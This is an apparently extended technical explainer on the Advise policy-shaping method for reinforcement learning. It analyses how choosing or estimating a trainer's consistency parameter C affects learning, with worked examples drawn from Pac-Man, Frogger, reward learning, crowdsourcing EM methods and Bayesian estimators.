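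Griffith and colleagues offer a similar explanation for another result at the same L and C. In Pac-Man, a competing method called Action Biasing scored 0.25, while Advise scored 0.13 with the true C. They attribute this partly to labels being frequent enough to compensate for Action Biasing relying too heavily on them, so the agent got "an extra push toward the goal". But in Frogger, Action Biasing scored 0.09 and Advise 0.22, so the extra push doesn't always help.

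Early in a run, the experience policy is also of little use. Griffith and colleagues started Bayesian Q-learning with random Q-values, so the labels were at first the agent's only information about which moves were good. An agent that gave the labels less weight then made more random moves and presumably lost more games.

The overconfidence of Bayesian Q-learning may also have favoured a high Ĉ. If the log-odds from experience are twice as large as they should be, doubling the weight of the labels restores the balance between labels and experience. For C = 0.8, that means a Ĉ of about 0.94. Griffith and colleagues' exploration parameter reduces this problem, but they tuned it for good performance, which doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities. Repeating the test with an experience policy of known accuracy would show whether the overconfidence matters.

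### Would the result hold for a worse trainer?

The sensitivity test used only one true C, but the competing methods provide indirect evidence about others. These methods also have settings for how far to trust a label, namely how many points it is worth and how quickly its influence fades. Action Biasing adds those points to the Q-values when the agent chooses an action, without changing what the agent has learned. With Control Sharing, the agent sometimes takes the action with the best labels. As with reward shaping, Griffith and colleagues tuned these settings only on perfect labels.

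The table gives their scores, Pac-Man first and Frogger second, on the scale where 0 is Bayesian Q-learning without a trainer. The published version appears to swap the values of L and C above the first two conditions here. In the paper's text, "reduced consistency" has C = 0.55, and the most extreme failure, Control Sharing's −2.87, occurred in that condition.

| Method | Reduced consistency (L = 1, C = 0.55) | Reduced frequency (L = 0.1, C = 1) | Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) |
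|---|---|---|---|
| Action Biasing | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control Sharing | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Advise, true C | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |

Advise gave the labels almost no weight when the trainer was right only 55% of the time, and it did about as well as an agent without a trainer. All three competing methods did much worse than that in Pac-Man.

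A further experiment varied only the number of points that Action Biasing assigned to a label, with more points meaning more trust in the labels. With a fairly good trainer (C = 0.8), values of 100, 500 and 1,000 could all produce good results in both games. With a poor trainer (C = 0.55), a value of 1,000 pushed performance in Pac-Man far below the baseline, and the best value was zero.

Advise with an inflated Ĉ would probably follow the same pattern. After five labels, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time at C = 0.8 and 41% of the time at C = 0.55. An agent that fully trusts such a majority will often override its own experience even after that experience has become more reliable. Yamagata and colleagues found that fixing Ĉ at 0.8 severely hurt performance when the trainer's true consistency was different, though some of their trainers were inverted.

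Advise has an advantage over the competing methods because C describes the trainer and doesn't change with the size of the game. On the Frogger board with 33,360 states, the competing methods barely affected learning because their influence settings suited the smaller board. But the harm from a wrong Ĉ can still change with the size of the game, because a larger game may spread the same labels over more states.

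This is a particular concern in continuous state spaces, where an agent rarely sees the same state twice. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, use a neural network to generalise from labelled states to similar ones, but leave wrong values of C to future work. As the assumed C approaches 1, the network's training objective becomes ordinary cross-entropy, which treats every label as correct. Even with the correct C, Wei and colleagues capped the network's influence and lowered the cap over time because they were worried that the network would fit false labels.

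### The opposite advice from reward learning

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies a robot that has to infer what a person wants from demonstrations, from choices between two trajectories, or from the moment at which the person stops it. The model assumes that people choose noisily, with the probability of each choice proportional to e^(β × its reward). The rationality coefficient β is zero for someone who chooses at random and infinite for someone who never makes a mistake.

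Such a person is equivalent to a trainer with C = e^β/(1+e^β) when choosing between two options whose rewards differ by one point. The log-odds step is then β, so a robot that assumes twice the true β makes the same error as an Advise agent with k = 2.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated people with different values of β in small grid worlds. The robot received five pieces of feedback and used either the true β, a default of 1, or a value fitted to earlier feedback. When people were much noisier than the default implied, the robot did significantly worse with the default than with the fitted value. When people were more reliable than the default implied, using the default did less harm. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who lack a good estimate to "err on the side of underestimation".

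The mathematical argument for this advice carries over to Advise quite well. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function has the highest likelihood at any assumed β, so underestimating β doesn't move another candidate above it. This guarantee is weak because all candidates tie at β = 0. A higher assumed β makes the robot more confident, and after a mistaken choice the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The damage from a false label in Advise similarly grows exponentially with the log-odds step.

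The conclusions differ largely because the agents use their beliefs differently to choose actions. The robot averages the reward functions it considers possible and acts to maximise that average, whereas an Advise agent chooses its actions at random, with probabilities set by its beliefs. This randomness causes much of the harm from a low Ĉ. If an Advise agent with no experience always took its most probable action instead, every Ĉ between 0.5 and 1 would lead to the same choice, and an underestimate would do no harm.

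Cederborg and colleagues' experiments with human trainers are consistent with this. They evaluated each policy by always taking its highest-rated action rather than by sampling, and their cautious Ĉ of 0.7 still produced clear gains. The average score rose from 426 without a trainer to 462 on one Pac-Man board, and from 354 to 413 on another. They didn't try other values, so a higher one might have done better.

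The robot also gets no reward from its environment that could reveal a mistaken belief, and with only five pieces of feedback, there is little chance that later answers will correct a bad one. Both differences make overestimates more dangerous than they were in the 2013 test. Another difference makes them less dangerous, because people in Ghosal and colleagues' model rarely get a choice wrong when a lot depends on it, while Advise assumes the same C everywhere. A trainer who makes most mistakes between nearly equal moves does less damage than a constant C suggests. The comparison also doesn't apply to inverted trainers, because β is never negative.

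Even in reward learning, an underestimate can do harm when the robot chooses its own questions. In one simulation, people were very good at comparing trajectories (β = 10) and very bad at demonstrating them (β = 0.1). A robot that assumed β = 1 for everything undervalued comparisons and chose its questions badly. An Advise agent that requests labels for the actions it is least sure about could make a similar mistake. If its Ĉ were too low, it would keep asking about actions that the trainer's earlier labels had already settled.

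Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people. Fitting β helped when the robot learned from demonstrations, which people gave through a deliberately difficult interface. It made little difference when the robot learned from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. These results support measuring β, but the evidence that high and low guesses differ in how much harm they do comes from the simulations and the mathematical argument.

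### A guarantee for guessing low

Nowak, in *Noisy Generalized Binary Search*, analyses an update that is even closer to the one in Advise. A searcher has a finite set of hypotheses, each of which predicts a yes or no answer to every possible question. It asks the question that divides its current beliefs most evenly and gets an answer that may be wrong. It then multiplies the weight of each hypothesis that agrees with the answer by Ĉ, and the weight of each one that disagrees by 1−Ĉ. (Nowak writes this in terms of error rates.)

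Nowak's guarantee requires Ĉ to be *below* the true C, so that the update is "not overly aggressive". With a further condition on the available questions and a small change in how the searcher picks them, the chance of ending up with the wrong hypothesis falls exponentially. The rate in the guarantee is proportional to

1 − [C × (1−Ĉ)/Ĉ + (1−C) × Ĉ/(1−Ĉ)]

With two hypotheses, the expression in square brackets is the average factor by which one answer multiplies the odds against the true hypothesis. For C = 0.8, this factor is 0.81 at Ĉ = 0.7, exactly 1 at the correct value, and 3.84 at Ĉ = 0.95. The rate is highest when the log-odds step is half its correct size, which for C = 0.8 happens at a Ĉ of about 0.67.

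The guarantee disappears at the correct value because a few very bad runs dominate the average. At Ĉ = 0.95, an answer divides the odds against the truth by 19 in four cases out of five and multiplies them by 19 in the fifth. Most runs move quickly towards the truth, but a few move very far from it. Nowak's condition is enough to prove success, but the search can succeed without it. With enough labels, any Ĉ on the same side of 0.5 as C still leads to the right answer.

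The average odds do matter to an Advise agent after the labels stop. By the rough rule for recovering through reward alone, the agent needs about 1/p visits to a state, where p is the probability it gives to the best action. That number is one plus the odds against the best action. For two actions and a trainer with C = 0.8, the average number of visits is:

| Ĉ | After 1 label | After 3 labels | After 5 labels |
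|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 (true) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 4.8 | 58 | 838 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

About 95% of the 838 comes from the one case in 3,125 where all five labels are wrong. A run of 300 games limits the harm such a case can do, so the 2013 test could not have shown its full extent. The harm would matter more for an agent that has to work for years with labels it collected at the start.

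Only the final answer counts for Nowak's searcher, whereas an Advise agent's results along the way matter too, so the guarantee doesn't account for the faster early gains that an overestimate can bring. The guarantee does allow some questions to be harder than others, as long as Ĉ is below the accuracy on the hardest one. For a trainer whose reliability varies, this suggests basing a cautious Ĉ on the states where the trainer is weakest, rather than on an average.

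*The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses a simpler approach of asking each question several times and accepting the majority answer. An Advise agent with Ĉ close to 1 nearly does this too, by following the majority of its labels. If the best action in each of Frogger's 256 states had five labels and C were 0.8, the majority would be wrong in about 15 states. With eleven labels, it would be wrong in about three. Nowak points out that repeating questions is less efficient than updating gradually, but these figures suggest roughly how many labels an agent needs before it can safely trust them completely.

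### Choosing a value

A high guess is reasonable when labels keep arriving for every state and a mistake loses only one game. For a trainer who is probably right about 80% of the time, a guess of 0.95 gives nearly the same chance of a good next move as a guess of 1. It also avoids the zero probabilities that a guess of 1 produces, which leave the agent unable to correct a false belief from reward.

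With only one or two labels per state, or with labels that stop early, a value around 0.7 is safer for the same trainer. Compared with the correct value, it lowers the chance of a good next move by four to six percentage points in the examples above, but it shortens the average recovery. A value of 0.55 is worse than 0.7 on both measures. Feedback may often be this limited in practice. Erskine and colleagues observe that Advise typically needs a lot of feedback before it helps noticeably, and that reliable trainers are scarce in fields such as healthcare.

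A low Ĉ isn't enough on its own when a single bad move could do serious damage, because it also makes the agent act more randomly. The designer could use a low Ĉ to weigh the labels against experience, then have the agent favour its highest-rated action more strongly than Advise does. This would allow the weight of the labels and the randomness of the actions to be set separately, whereas Advise controls both with Ĉ. It would also reduce exploration, and nobody has compared it with simply raising Ĉ.

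A designer can also narrow the range by testing the trainer. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β to 20 pieces of feedback on tasks whose reward function they already knew. For Advise, a designer could use states with an obvious answer, such as those where only one move escapes the ghost. With 20 labels from a trainer with C = 0.8, the estimate would have a standard error of about 0.09, so values from roughly 0.62 to 0.98 would remain plausible. The trainer will probably be less accurate in states where the answer isn't obvious, which is a reason to choose from the lower part of that range unless labels are plentiful.

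## How can the agent estimate the parameter from its own experience?

An agent that also learns from reward can estimate its trainer's accuracy without a separate test. Once it has learned which action is best in a state, it can count how many of the labels it received there were correct. Yamagata and colleagues built an estimator on this idea in 2019 and revised it in 2021.

The agent needs the trainer's labels because it doesn't yet know the best action, but it can't tell whether the labels are correct without knowing that action. The estimator therefore alternates between using a provisional C to judge which action is best and using that judgment to improve C.

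### Error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with the same problem in patient records. Clinicians who examine the same patient may disagree, and the patient's true condition may never be known. Dawid and Skene estimated each observer's error rates using expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for fitting a model when some of the data are hidden. The procedure, which they call "slow but sure", starts with a guess at the true answers and works out how often each observer matched them. It then uses those rates to weight the observers' answers, which improves the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

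*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) analyses a simpler version that is very close to Advise. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, and each annotator has a single probability of answering correctly. If the annotator is the trainer and the questions are "is this action the best one in this state?", that probability is C.

The main difference is that Yamagata and colleagues compare the trainer's answers with the experience policy, while methods of this kind usually compare annotators with one another. For example, the algorithm in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) infers each person's error rate from how often she agrees with the others, and it needs at least three people. An agent with one trainer has no other trainers to compare her with.

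### The two steps

For a given action in a given state, the trainer has given r "right" labels and w "wrong" labels, and Δ = r−w. The optimality flag is hidden. Before the agent looks at the labels, its experience policy gives the probability e that the flag is yes. The estimator also needs a provisional accuracy c for this state-action pair, and c starts at 0.5.

The E-step (for "expectation") computes P, the probability that the action is optimal given both experience and labels:

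P/(1−P) = e/(1−e) × (c/(1−c))^Δ

This is the Advise calculation with c in place of C and experience as the prior.

The M-step (for "maximisation") then asks what share of the labels was correct. If the action is optimal, the r "right" labels were correct, and if it isn't, the w "wrong" labels were. The agent doesn't know which, so it weights the two cases by their probabilities:

new c = (P × r + (1−P) × w) / (r+w)

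The agent repeats the E-step with the new c and alternates the two steps until c stops changing. Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before, so the procedure moves towards a maximum of the likelihood, though not always the global one.

Those formulas are from 2019 and use the per-action form of the feedback policy. In 2021 Yamagata and colleagues changed the E-step to the single-optimal-action form, so that labels on the other actions in the state also affect P. The M-step still counts only the labels on a. When a is the only labelled action in its state, the two versions give the same numbers. For an action with no labels, the M-step divides zero by zero, so a program has to skip that action.

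### Four "right" labels and one "wrong"

Suppose the trainer has labelled an action "right" four times and "wrong" once, and the other actions have no labels. The M-step then simplifies to c = 0.2 + 0.6 × P. The table shows the successive estimates for three values of e.

| Round | c if e = 0.7 | c if e = 0.5 | c if e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.500 | 0.380 |
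| 2 | 0.746 | 0.500 | 0.254 |
| 3 | 0.790 | 0.500 | 0.210 |
| 4 | 0.795 | 0.500 | 0.205 |
| Limit | 0.796 | 0.500 | 0.204 |

With e = 0.7, the first E-step returns P = 0.7, because at c = 0.5 the labels carry no evidence and P depends only on the agent's experience. The M-step raises c to 0.62. The labels now count as evidence, and since most of them are "right", P rises to 0.91. The agent's confidence in the action (P) and in the trainer (c) keep raising each other until P reaches 0.993. The estimate of c stops just short of 0.8, the share of "right" labels, because the agent still leaves a 0.7% chance that the action is bad and that four of the five labels were therefore mistaken.

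With e = 0.3, the same labels lead to the opposite conclusion, because the agent's experience suggests that the action is probably bad. The "right" labels therefore look like mistakes, and the trainer looks unreliable. After a round or two, the agent treats the trainer as inverted and reads each "right" label as further evidence that the action is bad.

With e = 0.5, the estimate c stays at 0.5 until something makes P differ from 0.5, because the labels have no weight while c is 0.5. This balance is unstable, so starting at c = 0.51 would send the estimate up towards 0.8, and starting at 0.49 would send it down towards 0.2.

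### The inverted trainer who gives the same labels

The labels fit the two mirror-image outcomes equally well. A trainer with C = 0.8 judging the best action gives a particular sequence of four "right" labels and one "wrong" with probability 0.8^4 × 0.2, or about 0.082. An inverted trainer with C = 0.2 judging a bad action gives the same sequence with the same probability. Collecting more labels on this action would give a more precise estimate of the share of "right" labels, but it wouldn't show which of the two trainers had given them.

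Crowdsourcing research usually settles the matter by assumption. Bonald and Combes assume that the crowd says "mostly the truth", because reversing everyone's error rate would leave the distribution of answers unchanged. Gao and Zhou's algorithm can converge to either the true answers or their opposites, and it selects the version in which the average annotator is right more than half the time. That works for a crowd if most of its members are competent. For a single trainer, the same approach would mean assuming that C is above 0.5, which rules out inverted trainers.

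Yamagata and colleagues instead use the agent's experience to choose between the two values, and a very slight preference is enough. With e = 0.51, the estimate in the example rises to 0.789 after about nine rounds, and with e = 0.49 it falls to 0.211. Yet the likelihood at the peak near 0.8 is only about e/(1−e) times as high as at the mirror value, which is 2.3 times for e = 0.7 and 1.04 times for e = 0.51. The estimator returns a single number, which doesn't show how close the two likelihoods were. A full distribution over C would retain both possibilities.

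EM can also converge to different estimates depending on its starting value, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out for the Dawid–Skene model in *Spectral Methods meet EM*. In the example with e = 0.7, any starting value below about 0.33 leads to an estimate of 0.24 instead of 0.80, even though experience favours the action. Starting at 0.5 avoids this because the first E-step then depends on experience alone.

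The ambiguity is exact when a state has two actions, exactly one of which is best, because swapping the best action and replacing C with 1−C leaves the probability of every possible set of labels unchanged. With more actions, the labels can help distinguish C from 1−C. If an agent tries four actions equally often and only one is best, a trainer with C = 0.8 labels 35% of the actions "right", and one with C = 0.2 labels 65% of them "right". So a trainer who approves of most random moves is probably inverted. Gao and Zhou use a similar relation to initialize their algorithm. The relation fails when half of the true answers are yes, because every annotator then says yes half the time.

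Yamagata and colleagues' estimator uses this information only crudely. In a four-action game, an experience policy with no preferences gives every action e = 0.25, so the tie in the table above doesn't arise. Four "right" labels and one "wrong" for an action then give an estimate of about 0.2. If the trainer's true C is 0.8, this estimate is wrong for the best action, but the other three actions get mostly "wrong" labels, which give a correct estimate of about 0.8. With plenty of labels and equal visits to all four actions, the average would be 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65, which is correctly above 0.5 but much lower than 0.8.

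### One label, and the average over many pairs

Most state-action pairs have far fewer than five labels, so their individual estimates are almost useless. With a single "right" label, the M-step reduces to c = P, so each round multiplies the odds of c by e/(1−e). For e = 0.7, the estimate goes through 0.70, 0.84, 0.93 and 0.97 towards 1. For e = 0.3, it goes to 0. A single "wrong" label does the reverse. The estimate therefore approaches 1 if the label agrees with the agent's experience and 0 if it disagrees. Several unanimous labels lead to the same extremes.

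Gao and Zhou warn that an EM estimate that reaches 0 or 1 stays there, and they keep theirs slightly inside that range. Yamagata and colleagues restart from 0.5 whenever they estimate a pair, so no pair is stuck for good. They then combine the pairs into one value for the trainer, which is the Ĉ that goes into the feedback policy. Each time the agent takes an action, it moves Ĉ part of the way towards the estimate for that state and action:

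new Ĉ = Ĉ + α × (c − Ĉ)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, an estimate of 0.796 would move Ĉ from 0.60 to about 0.62.

If the agent's experience makes it nearly certain about every action, the average estimate is close to C. Each pair's estimate is then close to the share of its labels that were correct. Pairs with one label have estimates near zero or one, but these also average out to C.

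When experience is less certain, the average is biased towards 0.5. Suppose each state has two actions, and experience gives one a 0.7 probability of being the better action and the other 0.3. Suppose also that these probabilities are well calibrated, so the favoured action is better in 70% of states. If the trainer has C = 0.8 and has labelled each pair once, a label agrees with experience with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, which is also the average estimate. More labels per pair don't help, because experience favours the wrong action in 30% of states and the estimates there settle near 0.2.

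Dawid and Skene's approach would do better on the same data because it fits one set of error rates per observer to all the patients at once. Here, that means using a single c in every E-step and summing the expected correct labels over all pairs before dividing. Pairs where experience favors the wrong answer would then no longer produce separate estimates that converge to the mirror value. A trainer with C = 0.8 should agree with experience 62% of the time, so the pooled estimate would settle at 0.8. Yamagata and colleagues' method needs only one pair at a time, so it takes little computation to run while the agent is playing, but it is less accurate until the experience policy is nearly certain. At e = 0.99, the bias is almost gone, with an average estimate of 0.794.

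Yamagata and colleagues average over the pairs the agent visits because those are the ones that matter under its current policy. Ĉ therefore estimates the trainer's accuracy in the parts of the game where the agent spends its time, and those parts may change as the agent improves. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C separately for different groups of states, which would reveal a trainer who is unreliable only in certain situations, but they leave this to future work.

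### How much each pair counts

A pair with ten labels in a familiar state should move Ĉ more than a pair with one label in a state the agent has barely explored. Both versions of the method set α accordingly. They multiply two quantities to get a weight for each state:

weight = (sum of |Q(s,a)| over all actions) × (number of labels in the state)

The Q-values are a proxy for how much the agent has learned about the state. If they all start at zero, a state the agent has learned nothing about has zero weight, which keeps most uninformed estimates out of the average.

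In 2019, Yamagata and colleagues set the learning rate α to 1/16 times the state's weight relative to a running average. A state with three times the average Q-value total and twice the average number of labels would have α = 6/16. They capped α at 1, where one pair's estimate replaces Ĉ completely.

The 2021 version derives the rate from an explicit goal, which is to minimise the expected squared error of the new Ĉ. Let λ be the precision of the current Ĉ (one divided by its expected squared error) and let λ(s) be the precision of the pair's estimate. If the two errors are independent, the best rate is

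α = λ(s) / (λ(s) + λ)

and the precision of the new Ĉ is the sum of the two. Yamagata and colleagues use the weight above for λ(s). Its units don't matter, because any constant factor cancels in the fraction.

This way of combining measurements is sensible when they are independent, but here they are not. An agent that passes through the same state in every game counts the same labels again each time, and λ grows as if each visit had brought new information.

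The Q-value total is also a poor measure of what the agent knows. In a state with four Q-values of 300, the total is 1,200, but the values don't favor any action. If one Q-value is 20 and the other three are zero, the total is only 20, yet the experience policy would choose the best action almost every time at the temperature of 1.5 used in the Pac-Man tests. With equal numbers of labels, the first state gets 60 times the weight of the second. Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the formula could be improved, and that it works only if the Q-values start at or near zero. The gap between the best and second-best Q-values would be a better measure.

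Ĉ can also jump to an extreme value at the start of learning. If λ begins at zero, the first pair with any weight gets α = 1, and Ĉ moves from 0.5 to that pair's estimate. If the pair has only one label, that estimate is at or very near 0 or 1, where the feedback policy treats a net label as practically conclusive. Later updates soon pull Ĉ back, and a program could avoid the problem by starting with a larger λ or by keeping Ĉ between, say, 0.05 and 0.95.

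### A trainer whose accuracy changes

If precision only ever accumulated, α would shrink towards zero and Ĉ would eventually stop moving. The 2021 version prevents this by fading the old precision at every update:

new λ = λ(s) + 0.98 × λ

In theory the decay factor should be 1, but Yamagata and colleagues set it to 0.98 to allow for a C that changes over time and for errors in their precision formula. If all states have equal weight, α levels off at about 0.02, so Ĉ is roughly an average over the last 50 updates. After a sudden change in the pair estimates, Ĉ moves halfway to its new value in about 35 updates. With the base rate of 1/16 used in 2019, this takes about 11 updates, but Ĉ is noisier. For C = 0.8, one label per pair and a nearly certain experience policy, the standard deviation of Ĉ would be about 0.07 with the 2019 rate and 0.04 with the newer one.

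There are good reasons to expect C to change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The paper also examines people who labelled simple images for a public dataset. Nine of them lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session, although all nine had passed the attention checks.

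C can also change because the agent's behaviour changes. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes an experiment in which people trained a virtual dog whose behaviour the experimenters had programmed in advance. The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well for two episodes, and the experimenters then compared people's feedback on its first step in the final episode. Feedback tended to be positive if the earlier behaviour had been bad and negative otherwise. A trainer like this might label a mediocre move "right" early on and "wrong" once the agent has improved. Advise treats each label as a judgement of whether the move is the best one, so the early label would be an error and the later one correct, and the trainer's C would rise without any change in skill.

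The decay factor solves only part of this problem, because it fades old estimates but not each pair's label counts r and w, which keep growing. Suppose the best action in a state has 16 "right" labels and 4 "wrong" ones from a trainer with C = 0.8, who then becomes inverted with C = 0.2. Even if the agent is certain from experience that the action is best, the pair's estimate falls to 0.5 only after about 20 more labels, and to 0.3 only after about 100. If the trainer labels one action in five, the agent needs about 500 visits to collect 100 labels.

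The feedback policy has the same weakness, because it applies the current Ĉ to every label the agent has received. When a good trainer gets tired and Ĉ falls, the agent also discounts the labels the trainer gave while fresh. Fading the counts would speed up the response but would also discard good evidence about the actions. The agent could instead record when each label arrived and apply the value of Ĉ from that period.

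It is possible to track changing accuracy without knowing the correct answers, at least with several annotators. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010) report in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* that their method follows each annotator's true accuracy quite well. Mou and colleagues' system handles drift by feeding an expert's recent successes and failures into a neural network, but somebody has to check the expert's answers afterwards. Yamagata and colleagues simulated only trainers with a constant C, so whether their estimator can track a changing C remains an open question.

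### The Pac-Man tests

In the 2021 experiments, the agent gathered experience on the 5×5 Pac-Man grid through ordinary Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration. Yamagata and colleagues first trained a separate Q-learning agent for 10,000 games, by which time it always cleared the board, and treated its preferred moves as the correct ones. The simulated trainers labelled one action in five (L = 0.2). Each result is an average over 200 trials of 2,000 games each.

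With a single trainer, an agent that estimated C learned faster the further C was from 0.5 in either direction, so trainers with C at 0.2 and 0.8 were about equally useful. The severe losses with Ĉ fixed at 0.8 occurred when the same tests were repeated without estimation.

Another experiment used a group of eight trainers, with C spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. The agent estimated each trainer's C separately, without comparing one trainer's labels with another's, so the experiment was in effect eight tests of the single-trainer estimator in one run. All eight estimates converged towards the true values. The agent clearly outperformed both Q-learning without trainers and an agent that assumed 0.8 for everyone. The latter was a weak baseline. If all eight trainers label the best action once, an average of 4.4 labels are "right" and 3.6 are "wrong", so an agent that trusts everyone equally learns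 very little from them.

The convergence is good evidence that experience can distinguish C from 1−C. An average over 200 trials could hide a few that ended near 1−C, but not many, because for a trainer with C = 0.2, every 5% of trials that ended near 0.8 would raise the average by 0.03. The game also suits the method. With rewards of 500 points and a temperature of 1.5, a Q-value advantage of 10 points gives the better of two actions a probability of 99.9%, so the bias from an uncertain experience policy disappears once the Q-values are accurate.

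The trainers also suited the method, because their errors were independent and their C was constant, as the model assumes. They had learned from the same rewards as the agent, so agent and trainer would tend to agree on which moves were good. When two moves are equally good, though, the simulated trainer approves of only one, and an agent that prefers the other will count correct labels as errors. Griffith and colleagues removed such ties. Yamagata and colleagues don't mention doing so, but their estimates still converged, so ties probably didn't matter much in this game.

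When the trainer is inverted, beating a fixed Ĉ of 0.8 is a weak test, since any method that detected the inversion would do so. Comparing the agent with one that uses the true C is more demanding. Yamagata and colleagues write that their agent learned almost as fast as it would have with the true C. Erskine and colleagues later repeated the single-trainer test with a successor to the estimator and true values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Their agent did well at all four values when it estimated C, but it did best when the trainer's C was 0.8 and the agent had that value built in. They conclude that a designer who knows C should use it.

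The agent has to learn something about the game before it can judge the trainer, so it unavoidably loses some of the benefit of the labels, which are most valuable before it has learned anything. The delay does less harm than it might because the agent keeps all its labels. When Ĉ moves from 0.5 to 0.8, labels that had no effect on the agent's choices immediately gain their full weight.

### The wearable-sensor study

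In their first test, in 2019, Yamagata and colleagues used two activity-recognition programs as trainers instead of simulated trainers. The agent ran on a wristband that recognises activities such as walking and sitting. Every five seconds, the agent chose between a low-power set of measurements and a more informative, high-power set. After 20 minutes it received a single reward, which penalised both recognition errors and power consumption. The trainers recognised the same activities from other sensors in the house, one using infrared motion detectors and the other using depth cameras. If the low-power measurements led to the same activity as a trainer's own sensors, the trainer labelled the low-power option "right" and the high-power one "wrong". If only the high-power measurements matched, and the wristband was still within its power budget, the trainer labelled the high-power option "right".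 Otherwise it gave no label.

The agent with trainers learned faster than Q-learning alone and ended with a higher reward. Both estimates of C rose from 0.5 during learning, and the camera's ended slightly above the motion detector's. Yamagata and colleagues had expected the camera to be the better trainer, and took the small gap as a sign that choosing the two values in advance would have been hard.

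Nobody knew which choice of measurements was optimal at each moment, so the true C of each trainer was unknown and the study couldn't show whether the estimates were accurate. It also didn't include an agent with a fixed Ĉ, so the improvement over Q-learning may have come entirely from the labels and not from estimating their reliability. The agent had only two actions, so labels alone couldn't distinguish C from 1−C, and the agent had to rely on the experience policy to do so. But the labels had influenced the agent's experience from the start, so the rising estimates could mean either that the agent had discovered that its trainers were right or that it had learned to behave as they recommended.

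## What is gained by keeping a distribution over the parameter?

Erskine and colleagues replaced the single estimate of C with a probability distribution over its possible values. They expected this to let a designer build in what is already known about a trainer, and to help the agent make fewer serious mistakes when it has few labels, because the distribution records how uncertain the estimate is. Prior knowledge does help, although a badly chosen prior can do harm for a long time. The second benefit is more doubtful, because with few labels Erskine and colleagues' approximation makes the agent trust its trainer more than an exact calculation would.

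### Counting labels with a Beta distribution

The Beta distribution describes beliefs about a number between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β (this α is unrelated to the learning rate in the previous section), and its density at C is proportional to

C^(α−1) × (1−C)^(β−1)

A Beta(α, β) distribution over the trainer's accuracy has a mean of α/(α+β). If the agent could see which labels were correct, it would add the number of correct labels to α and the number of incorrect ones to β, and the result would still be a Beta distribution. The starting values of α and β therefore act like labels that the agent counted before training. Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but the first has the weight of 10 labels and the second the weight of 100.

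The agent can't see which labels were correct, so it has to infer C and the best action in each state together. An exact calculation would have to cover every combination of best actions, and 100 states with four actions each have 4^100 combinations. Erskine and colleagues instead use variational inference, which finds the closest match to the true posterior within a simpler family of distributions. They use a family in which C is independent of which actions are best.

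The algorithm starts by taking the experience policy as its estimate of P, the probability that each action is the best in its state. It then goes through every labelled action, with its r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones, and adds up

expected correct labels = sum of [P × r + (1−P) × w]

expected incorrect labels = sum of [(1−P) × r + P × w]

Adding these totals to α and β gives a new distribution for C, Beta(A, B). The agent uses it to recalculate the probability that each action is best:

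P ∝ experience policy × e^(Δ × [ψ(A) − ψ(B)])

This is the single-optimal-action form of Advise with ψ(A) − ψ(B) as the log-odds step. The digamma function ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. It appears here because the average of log(C/(1−C)) over the Beta distribution is ψ(A) − ψ(B). When A and B are whole numbers and A is larger, this difference equals 1/B + 1/(B+1) + … + 1/(A−1). For values above about 2, ψ(x) is close to log(x − ½), so the step is roughly the log-odds the agent would get after subtracting half a label from each count.

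The two updates alternate until the distribution for C stops changing or the program reaches a maximum number of rounds. The agent then uses the final P directly as its policy. With several trainers, each has a separate Beta distribution, and their contributions to the exponent add up.

Suppose a state has two actions, experience doesn't favour either of them, and the only trainer has labelled action a "right" twice. With a prior of Beta(9, 1), the updates proceed as follows:

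| Round | Distribution for C | Step per net label | Odds that a is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(10, 2) | 1.83 | 39 |
| 2 | Beta(10.95, 1.05) | 2.84 | 296 |
| 3 | Beta(10.99, 1.01) | 2.92 | 342 |
| 4 | Beta(10.99, 1.01) | 2.92 | 343 |

In the first round, the agent treats action a as equally likely to be better or worse, so it counts one label as correct and one as incorrect. The prior still favours the trainer, which raises the odds that a is better, and in the next round the agent counts almost two labels as correct.

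### Better estimates from pooling

The new method also corrects the bias towards 0.5 in Yamagata and colleagues' point estimator, because it adds up expected labels over all pairs before estimating C. In the earlier example, where the true value was 0.8 and the point estimator averaged 0.62, the new method's mean would approach 0.8 with enough labels.

Keeping a distribution over the parameter also removes the need for a learning rate and for weights based on Q-values. It requires more computation, because each round covers every labelled pair and not just the one the agent has visited.

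None of this requires a distribution, however, because Dawid and Skene's method also pools the data but keeps a single number for each error rate. If the 2025 method beats the 2021 one in an experiment, the improvement could therefore come from pooling rather than from the distribution.

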